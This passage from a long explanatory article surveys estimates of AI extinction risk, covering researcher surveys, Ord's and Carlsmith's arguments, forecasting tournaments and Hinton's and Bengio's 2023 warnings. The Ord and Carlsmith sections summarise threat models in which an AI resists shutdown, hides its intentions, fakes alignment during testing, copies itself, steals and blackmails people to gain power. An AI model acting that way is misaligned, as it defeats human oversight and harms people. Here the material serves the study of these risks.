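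About 68% of respondents thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts also asked some respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% of them answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Many of those who gave these answers must have seen a risk of catastrophe themselves.

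### Researchers who work on language

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced chatbots. Their survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), asked whether respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed. The survey did not ask for a probability.

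This is hard to compare with a median of 5%, because one person might call an event plausible at 1% and another only at 20%. Agreeing with the statement also does not imply expecting extinction, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, as most participants in the 2008 Oxford survey seem to have assumed. Some respondents objected that "all-out nuclear war" was too extreme and said they would have agreed with something milder. Others disliked the suggestion that AI makes decisions, since people choose the data, design and uses of every system.

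The sample was also weaker, since the 327 respondents in the target group made up only about 5% of active researchers in the field, and 37% had heard of the survey through Twitter. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely to agree. Michael and colleagues suggested that these groups might have less faith in society's ability to manage dangerous technology because existing systems had disproportionately harmed them. If so, some of the 36% who agreed were expressing distrust of the people in charge of AI more than predicting what AI will do.

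### "Half of AI researchers"

The 2022 survey became famous through "The AI Dilemma", a talk that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology gave in the spring of 2023. Harris told the audience that 50% of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. The sports and entertainment site BroBible left the 10% out of its headline about the talk, which stated that half of AI researchers believed AI could cause human extinction. In *Time*, Max Tegmark included the 10% but did not mention that the question was about losing control of AI.

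Harris's figure came from the question about inability to control AI, which had the highest median in the survey. Only 162 people answered it, and they gave a probability for extinction or permanent disempowerment, not extinction alone. It would have been more careful to say that about half of the 162 researchers who answered one version of the question put the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more.

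A rebuttal from May 2023, which appeared on Upcarta as *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, overcorrected by giving the response rate as 4%, which is roughly the 162 people who answered this question divided by the 4,271 contacted. Most respondents never saw the question, because AI Impacts had assigned different versions at random to keep the survey short. The relevant response rate was 17%. The small size of the group made the result less precise, but the group was no less representative of everyone who responded.

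Some news reports, by contrast, understated the 2023 figures. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called the 5% an "average estimate", and IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called it the "mean prediction", but the mean was 16.2%. Another report, which OODA Loop reposted, said that almost 58% of researchers gave a 5% chance of extinction or another extremely bad outcome, when they had given 5% *or more*.

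Readers can also mistake the median for a share of people. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warned that "median 5%" does not mean that about 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome, a finding that "would be much less alarming". Sophos had made a similar mistake with Müller and Bostrom's survey.

### Were the worried more likely to answer?

The response rate was 15%, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Grace replied to this objection at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The invitation did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few people can have quit when they came to the extinction questions. People who had given little or no thought to the social impact of superhuman machines had a median of 5% on those questions, the same as everyone else, and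 they are unlikely to have taken part out of a passion for the subject.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives some idea of how a self-selected sample answers. It reports a survey of people who came to an event about the subject at Harvard. Their mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment before the event was 50.5%. The conference authors gave far lower probabilities, though they answered a slightly different question more than two years earlier.

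Grace's evidence makes it very unlikely that committed activists produced the 5% median. It is less reassuring about the exact number, because a modest difference between respondents and non-respondents would be enough to change it. On the question with five outcomes, 57.8% of respondents in 2023 gave "extremely bad" a probability of 5% or more. Let *q* be the share of non-respondents who would have done the same. The share among everyone contacted is then

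0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × *q*.

The true median would be below 5%, perhaps 2% or 3%, if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have given 5% or more. That is only nine percentage points below the share of respondents who did, and nobody can rule out a difference of that size. The median would be unlikely to fall to zero, though, unless non-respondents were very different from respondents.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. In the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said that surveys like this probably attract junior people with less email. She was right that senior researchers respond less often. In 2023, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person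 contacted, and in 2016, respondents had about 40% fewer citations than non-respondents on average. But Grace and colleagues found that most of the characteristics they checked, including citations, had little to do with people's views on the overall outcome, so the shortage of senior researchers may not have mattered much.

Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Authors there might well have rated extinction lower and present harms higher. Including them would have broadened the sample but probably not moved the median far, because they are a small part of the field.

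### Were the questions any good?

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He objected that the questions invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. He thought such vague ideas distracted people from more urgent problems. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to answer them. He thought they were written from the point of view of people who already believed in existential risk, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built.

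The complaint about the assumption applies to the question with five outcomes, but not to the direct questions about extinction. Those questions did not include the assumption, and their mean answers were higher. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because people without a particular mechanism in mind cannot easily explain what evidence would change their number. But naming a mechanism also has a drawback, as seen with the question about inability to control AI.

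Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. They surely were not, since the survey took 16 minutes and asked them to think about dozens of other things. Only 10% said they had given the social impact of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought. Being good at building AI also does not by itself make someone good at judging whether it will kill everyone. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey, found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

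The respondents' other forecasts give further reason for caution. In 2023 they gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not give even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation until 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so these dates should be close together, not 69 years apart. Their record on nearer events is mixed. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 respondents expected AI to reach about four of the survey's milestones by January 2022. It reached two, both earlier than forecast. For example, the respondents had given even odds to AI beating professional game testers on all Atari games by 2033, and it did so in 2020.

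Some critics think that researchers who answered 5% may have meant "almost never", since people unused to very small probabilities might write a small whole number when they mean one in a million. In a forecasting study from 2023, members of the public gave far lower odds of extinction after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that this explains the researchers' answers. She argues that someone who means one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%, and that the many people who wrote 10% or 50% probably meant roughly what they wrote. Her argument is persuasive about the median, though some people who answered 1% may well have meant something much smaller.

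Grace acknowledges that because the questions combined extinction with disempowerment, nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that it is a small part. Several respondents wrote comments about catastrophes that people would survive. Headlines omitted this limitation, and reports of "a 5% chance of extinction" therefore probably overstated how likely the typical respondent thought extinction was.

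When researchers are asked an open question about their concerns, they seldom mention extinction first. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which the most frequent answers to such a question were malicious use, misuse and misinformation. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, since a person can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still mention misinformation first because it is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of those who answered thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

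### Who paid for it

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives money to reduce existential risks, funded the 2023 survey. AI Impacts has also received money from other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruism, told Scientific American that some people in AI were uncomfortable with the movement's focus on existential risk.

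Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than outsiders supposed. She wrote in the FAQ that money for this kind of work had been easy to find, so there was little reason to please funders. Much of the money went to paying respondents, which makes a biased sample less likely. She argued that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then reintroduce it out of obligation to the funder.

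The funding probably influenced what AI Impacts studied. A group with other interests might never have asked about extinction, or might have asked far more questions about discrimination. But there is no sign that the funding influenced how researchers answered. AI Impacts put the anonymous responses online, so critics who doubted the analysis could redo it.

### What a steady median implies

The October 2023 survey showed almost no change in opinion, although public statements about extinction became far more common that year. On both direct questions, the medians were the same as in 2022 and the means moved by about a point or less. The median on the question with five outcomes was the same as in 2016. At least among conference authors, the public warnings did not follow a widespread change in belief. Few people had asked them, but many had thought since 2016 that there was a real chance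 of catastrophe.

Researchers did come to take the problem more seriously. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, and was 70% in 2023. AI Impacts also showed respondents a short argument by Stuart Russell that advanced AI might do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. The share who called this an important problem, or one of the most important in the field, rose from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023. Most of the growth in support for safety research came before ChatGPT, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome did not change. This fits the idea that concern about AI became more respectable but not much more intense.

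The second change was that researchers expected powerful AI sooner. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. The risk questions that had a 2016 or 2022 counterpart set no deadline, so they could not show whether researchers thought the near-term danger had changed. The 5% estimate could therefore stay the same even if researchers had become more worried about the next two decades.

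The steady median may also hide changes that cancelled out. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance tripled from 3% to 9% without changing the median. The respondents were also mostly different people. In 2023 the typical respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so most had entered it after the first survey. If veterans had become more worried while less worried newcomers joined the field, the median could have stayed at 5% even if many people had changed their minds.

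AI Impacts conducted a fourth survey in 2024. In July 2025 Grace wrote that the results "should be out soon", in reply to a forum question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* In June 2026 the FAQ still described them as "coming soon".

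## Step-by-step estimates and forecasting panels, 2020 to 2026

AI Impacts' questionnaire took researchers about 16 minutes and covered dozens of other things besides human extinction. From 2020 on, a few people spent far longer on the extinction question and published their reasoning along with their numbers, and one institute paid forecasters to argue about it for months. The extra effort showed where people disagreed but did not bring them to agreement.

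### Ord's one in ten

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published *The Precipice* in March 2020. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six overall and one in ten from "unaligned artificial intelligence", a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. These figures include permanent collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, so his probability of extinction from AI must be below one in ten.

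Ord wrote that he started from the expert community's overall view, which he took to be about a one in two chance that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task would arrive within the century. His estimate of one in ten therefore implies roughly a one in five chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives.

Ord took the one in two from surveys and based the one in five on an argument. In an extract from the book, Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), he argues that human values are too complex to write down by hand and that nobody knows how to make a machine learn them fully. Like Bostrom, he thinks a highly intelligent machine with the wrong goals would resist being switched off and hide its intentions until it was too strong to stop. Even without robots, it could copy itself across the internet, take over insecure computers, steal money, and pay or blackmail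 people to act for it, all of which human criminals have already done.

The same extract cites the 2016 survey of conference authors for both the date by which they gave such AI a 50% chance of arriving and the median 5% probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome. Ord's estimate is therefore not independent of that survey, and treating the two as separate evidence would count some opinions twice.

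Ord warned that his numbers were meant to show the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low, a range of about 3% to 30% for AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, found even that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject. It also pointed out that Ord never defined "unaligned". He wrote mostly about an AI system seizing control, but he also mentioned deliberate misuse and a gradual shift to a future run by AI, and it is unclear whether his one-in-ten estimate includes them.

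Some of the argument soon became dated. In a talk four years later, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said he had been thinking of game-playing agents, which learn to beat an opponent and know nothing about human values. Language models are not inherently agents, and they have read an enormous amount about what people value, so the problem was now getting them to care about those values. But the world's largest companies were now racing each other to build these models, which gave the companies a reason to cut corners on safety.

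### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, set out six premises that together lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each premise a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the six gives the probability that all of them are true.

The argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they could gain from having power over people.

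| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Final product if this premise rises by ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 5.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 5.8% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 6.4% |
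| 4. Some systems in use do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

Carlsmith based the first figure on his own and his colleagues' forecasts of AI progress. He left a 20% chance that the second premise was false because collections of narrow, specialized programs might do most of the useful work without any of them making plans.

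Carlsmith had the most trouble with the third premise. Developers train a system by selecting for good behavior, and they do not directly control or understand the goals that result. But he thought it might not be very hard to train away most power-seeking, and he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be aligned, but only if it cared about being released and nobody caught it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises and lists a related condition, that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

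On the fourth premise, Carlsmith expected the least cautious developers to use risky systems and pressure the rest to follow. He also expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, which is partly why he went no higher than 65%. The fifth premise requires a much larger failure than the fourth. The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and a society that had suffered it might respond with recalls, laws or bans. He said he had not thought much about the sixth premise.

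Carlsmith's 5% is the probability that humanity is permanently disempowered and that this is an existential catastrophe. His probability of extinction by the same route would be lower, because all six premises could be true without anyone dying. He names destruction and even extinction as one way humanity could be disempowered, but he also describes AI systems gaining power peacefully by selling useful goods and services.

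Adding ten points to any one premise raises the result by at most a quarter, as the last column shows. The increase is largest for premises 3 and 5, which go from 40% to 50%. Changing all the premises in the same direction has a much larger effect. If the first five rise by ten points and the sixth becomes certain, the result is 12.7%. If all six fall by ten points, it is 1.6%. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

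In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared, Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%. The note gives only the new total, so it does not show which premises he now considered more likely. He may have raised the probability of every premise a little, since adding ten percentage points to each is enough to bring the total above 10%. The note is still clearer evidence of a changed belief than most surveys offer, because the same person answered the same question with the same deadline.

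Carlsmith's original chance of catastrophe if the technology becomes available by 2070 is about 8% (5.1% divided by the 65% for the first premise). Ord's corresponding figure is 20%. Part of the gap may be because Carlsmith left out misuse, which Ord may have included, and counted only catastrophes by 2070, which would leave a system first built in 2065 little time to cause one.

### Do long chains make the answer too low?

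Carlsmith discussed an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the field's most pessimistic writers, calls the "multiple stage fallacy". Dividing almost any conclusion into enough steps can make it look improbable, because people dislike giving very high probabilities. If six steps are all certain to happen but a forecaster never gives any of them more than 90%, the forecaster's overall estimate will be at most 0.9^6, or 53%. With ten steps, it will be at most 35%.

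People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems have seized enough power to do a trillion dollars of damage, then testing, regulation and the warnings from smaller accidents have all failed. Someone who pictures today's world when judging premise 5 will give it too low a probability. A catastrophe could also occur even if one of the premises is false, for example if somebody builds a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith accepted this last point and said he would add a percentage point or two for it.

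His main reply was that a short argument can hide the same conditions without removing them, and some events really do require many things to go wrong. He also reworked the argument with three premises:

65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%.

The short version gave almost the same answer as the six premises. This would be stronger evidence if someone else had done the calculation, because Carlsmith already knew the six-premise answer and admitted that he had grown used to thinking in those terms. A better test would give the short version to one group and the long version to another.

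He mentioned two reasons his estimate might be too high. Specific stories about the distant future usually turn out wrong, often for reasons nobody considered. And the people he discussed AI with most, his friends and colleagues, were "*heavily* selected" for being worried about it.

### Asking people who work on safety

Surveys of safety researchers have the same selection problem. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term risks from AI at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centers. Forty-four replied. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. The other was how likely the same loss was to result from too little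 technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%.

Neither question had a deadline or mentioned extinction. A future in which everyone lives comfortably but humanity achieves only a fraction of what it might have could count as "drastically less" valuable. Bensinger later said that he would count the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential as drastic, whereas Ord's definition requires the loss of most of it.

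The answers also varied greatly by employer. On the question about AI systems' behavior, the median was 70% among the five respondents who named MIRI as their employer and 26% among those who named another. A separate survey at about the same time reached 75 people in much the same community. Their median for an existential catastrophe due to AI was only 10%, even though that question also covered misuse. That survey had proportionally fewer respondents from MIRI, and its menu of answers, with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, may have made low answers seem more normal.

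Respondents to Bensinger's survey gave higher estimates than most individual researchers had given in public, which he had roughly expected from private conversations. He thought pessimists had more reason to keep quiet, because someone who calls a risk small but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it large sounds like a crank. One reader agreed, having noticed himself giving uncharacteristically low probabilities of powerful AI arriving soon when he talked to people who might be put off by high ones.

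If this were common, public estimates could rise later without anyone becoming more worried. But another reader pointed out that earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower figures than Bensinger's, so anonymity alone could not explain the difference. His respondents may have been an unusually worried group, or worried people may have been more willing to answer a survey from MIRI. Even Bensinger had expected more pessimism from his colleagues in one respect, predicting that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organizations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents did.

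In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

The question did not mention AI, though reports could easily call the result a 25% chance that AI kills everyone. Most respondents presumably had AI in mind, but one wrote that extinction would most likely come from something like a nuclear war after civilization collapsed. Another put extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

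The respondents gave a median date of 2033 for AI able to automate more than 90% of jobs. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences over timing account for only about 6% of the variation in those estimates. Most of the disagreement must have had other sources, such as how hard alignment is or what counts as disempowerment.

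People who think the danger is silly do not become leaders in AI safety, so the sample does not represent AI researchers in general. It may not represent the most alarmed people well either. Critics complained that the guest list favored one social circle and had too few people from MIRI, the movement to pause AI, and academic machine learning. More people from the first two groups would probably raise the median, and more academics would probably lower it.

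The 2026 median of 25% is slightly below the 30% that Bensinger found in 2021. The questions and respondents differed too much to show that worry had fallen, but the results give no sign that safety specialists became much more pessimistic during five years of rapid progress in AI.

### A tournament about the end of the world

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether worried experts and skilled forecasters would agree if they had time, evidence and money. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts on AI and other dangers and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, mostly about politics and economics.

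Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, moved into mixed teams, and finally saw another team's arguments. They could revise their numbers throughout, and the institute gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

For distant questions, the organizers used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants predicted each other's answers and those who came closest were rewarded. This gives people a reason to think hard and take opposing views seriously, and some evidence suggests that people who are good at it also make better short-term forecasts. But it rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, so if everyone shares a mistake, the person who predicts that mistake wins. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the best predictors of others' views gave lower probabilities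 of catastrophe and extinction, but that may only mean they were good at judging a mostly skeptical crowd.

Unlike most surveys, the tournament kept extinction separate from lesser disasters. It defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. A catastrophe, as the economist and co-author Ezra Karger explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. These were the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

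| Event caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Both groups thought most AI catastrophes would leave survivors, since the experts put the probability of extinction at about a quarter of that of catastrophe, and the superforecasters put it at about a fifth. At the 2008 Oxford conference, the median estimate for superintelligent AI causing extinction had been the same as the median for it killing a billion people.

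The disagreement was not mainly about whether powerful AI was coming. When the organizers asked superforecasters to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction rose from about 0.2% to 1%. That was still only a third of what the AI experts said without that assumption.

Months of debate changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Some blamed the format, because with 59 questions to cover, people wrote hasty notes to a dozen or so anonymous teammates and waited a week or more for a reply. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, said that many of his colleagues took recent progress for another round of hype and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Others thought the superforecasters had the stronger case, because extinction by AI would involve some sort of struggle with humanity, and knowing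 how to train a neural network does not qualify someone to predict how a war would go.

The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Experts who volunteered to discuss human extinction for months, and didn't drop out, were probably more worried than most. The background material may have influenced both groups, because it listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, and four of them were exactly 5%.

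The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a smaller, more intensive version with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the skeptical group at 0.12%. Neither group moved far toward the other. They were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The skeptics, who expected the world to change more slowly, gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%.

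### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions that would be settled within a few years, so its organizers could check those forecasts. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and the experts had given 24.6%. The superforecasters had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

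Their forecasts of spending had similar problems. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had probably already cost about $60 million to train.

These results do not show that the experts were also right about extinction. Over all the questions settled so far, on AI and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found no clear relationship between a person's short-term accuracy and their estimate of long-term risk. Early results necessarily favor people who expect fast progress, because a forecast that AI will not do something before 2035 can be proved wrong in 2025, while a forecast that it will do so by 2030 cannot be proved wrong until 2030.

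The results do undermine one reason for the superforecasters' low figures, their belief that powerful AI was far away. Correcting that belief might bring their estimate closer to the 1% they gave when told to assume human-level AI by 2070. To reach 3%, let alone 20%, they would also have to change their minds about how dangerous such AI would be, which no benchmark directly tests.

### Expert panels in 2026

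The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts and superforecasters. In its ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, it asked whether AI would cause an event before the end of 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster gave it 70%, and the public gave it 35%.

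The superforecasters' 70% is more than 180 times the 0.38% that the tournament's superforecasters gave in 2022 for extinction, because it refers to a far smaller event. A single airliner crash caused by faulty AI would count. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

The published highlights of the wave do not include a probability of extinction. The worst event in them is an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and the experts estimated it for two different futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Their medians were:

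| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both figures for 2100 are below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 for almost the same event, even though those experts were not told to assume rapid progress. The two groups were recruited differently, and the tournament had drawn heavily on effective altruists, so the lower figures probably don't mean that experts became less worried. The gap does suggest that the estimate for a given disaster can depend as much on which experts answer as on four years of news about AI.

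Another large panel produced more alarming results at about the same time. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years on current trends. According to the University of Queensland (2026), an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed over a million people, cost over $100 billion, or brought down democracy and civil rights worldwide. Hurricane Katrina would have met the financial threshold, since it cost about $160 billion by Carlsmith's figures.

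## Prominent researchers speak out in 2023

Before 2023, most people who published a probability of catastrophe from AI were specialists little known outside their field. On March 14, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable language model than the one that had made ChatGPT famous. Within eleven weeks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were both warning that AI might end humanity. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun, a friend of both, thought they were wrong about the danger.

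### The pause letter

On March 22 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that the letter gathered over 30,000 signatures. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed it, but no major lab paused. The letter warned of losing control of civilization, which is closer to disempowerment than to extinction, and gave no probability.

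Some of the angriest critics were researchers who also wanted to restrain AI companies. They studied harms such as biased software in hiring and policing, and they objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and left out the harm the industry was already causing. Some also complained that people worried about extinction assigned probabilities to catastrophes without evidence. Those people responded that the critics dismissed the danger without a sound argument.

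Bristow and colleagues think "two hostile camps" is a caricature, since both groups distrust AI companies and support many of the same rules. But they identify one real difference, in how likely each group thinks an uncontrollable AI is. One group expects such systems to become possible eventually, while the other thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The dispute over priorities was therefore partly about a probability, although the letter's signatories had not stated one.

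### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton did not sign the letter. He worked for Google and later told the *New York Times* that he had not wanted to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he quit. The newspaper reported his resignation on May 1. Hinton then said on Twitter that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had acted responsibly.

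Hinton had become more willing to speak, but his beliefs had also changed. In a conversation reported in a 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Nick Bostrom, Hinton said he did not expect anything like superintelligence before 2070. He already placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless" because he thought political systems would use the technology to terrorize people. In 2023 he told the *Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer did. LeCun, who had worked with him in the 1980s, told The Hub, a Canadian news site, that Hinton had been through "some sort of epiphany".

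Hinton gave two main reasons. The first was that language models seemed to learn very efficiently. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had perhaps one trillion, yet GPT-4 stored far more facts than any person knows. He concluded that computers might have a better way of learning than the brain does.

The second reason was that digital systems can share what they learn. Thousands of identical copies of a model can each study different data, then combine the resulting changes to their connections, so that every copy learns from the data the others studied. People have to explain what they learn to each other slowly, in words. Hinton thought this advantage would let machines overtake us, and he knew of few cases in which a less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one.

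The second reason is stronger than the first. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its broad knowledge does not prove that it learned better from each page. But any digital system would have the advantages of copying and sharing.

### Hinton's numbers

The *Times* interview that announced Hinton's resignation contained no percentage, although some reports connect his estimate of 10% to 20% with the resignation. Two months earlier, while he was still at Google, the broadcaster CBS asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. "It's not inconceivable," he replied. "That's all I'll say."

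His first precise figure seems to have come that autumn, during an argument on X, as Twitter was by then called. He later gave others to CBS, to the BBC, and in a question-and-answer session at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems:

| Date | Figure | What it referred to |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023, on X | 10% | Human extinction within 30 years if governments do not regulate AI strongly |
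| May 2024, BBC | 50% | Having to confront an AI that tries to take over, 5 to 20 years from then |
| June 2024, METR | Over 50% | Existential threat, by his own judgment alone |
| June 2024, METR | 10% to 20% | Existential threat, after allowing for other experts' opinions |
| December 2024, BBC | 10% to 20% | Human extinction within 30 years |
| April 2025, CBS | 10% to 20% | AI taking over |

Hinton's range of 10% to 20% therefore dates from about the beginning of 2024. Musk had attributed it to him by March, and Hinton stated it himself in the METR session, published in June.

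Hinton also said at METR that he personally thought the risk was above 50%, but had lowered his figure because other well-informed people thought the risk was much smaller. This is reasonable, since they may know something he doesn't, but it means that the number most often quoted as his opinion partly reflects the opinions of people who disagree with him. If other prominent scientists make the same adjustment, their published estimates will be more alike than their independent judgments.

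In December 2024 a BBC interviewer asked Hinton whether he had changed his earlier estimate of 10%. He answered "Not really" and gave a range of 10% to 20%. *The Guardian* reported that he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, though Hinton apparently thought he was repeating his earlier view.

He described his estimate to CBS in 2025 as "just a wild guess", a phrase he also used to CNN, so the difference between 10% and 20% means little. His warning is still meaningful because his view had changed since 2015, when his gut feeling was that the whole problem was more than half a century away.

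### Bengio's essays

Bengio was also surprised by the progress of language models, but what worried him was that it had required no new ideas. He told The Hub in June 2023 that the recent advances "were not even scientific advances", because they had come from using more computing power and more data. If researchers could get this far that way, he could no longer count on having decades to prepare. He thought the models still lacked deliberate reasoning, the ability to think a problem through before answering. Many people were working on this, and he said it might take them a few years or decades. In late 2024, companies began selling models trained to reason at length, so at least part of what he thought was missing arrived early in that range.

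In May 2023 Bengio published an essay on his website, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. He argued that the brain is a biological machine, so a machine with human-level intelligence is possible. A computer that could learn as well as a person would soon surpass people, he wrote, because it can also read faster, remember more and share what it learns. Such a system would be dangerous if it acted on its own and pursued goals that conflicted with ours.

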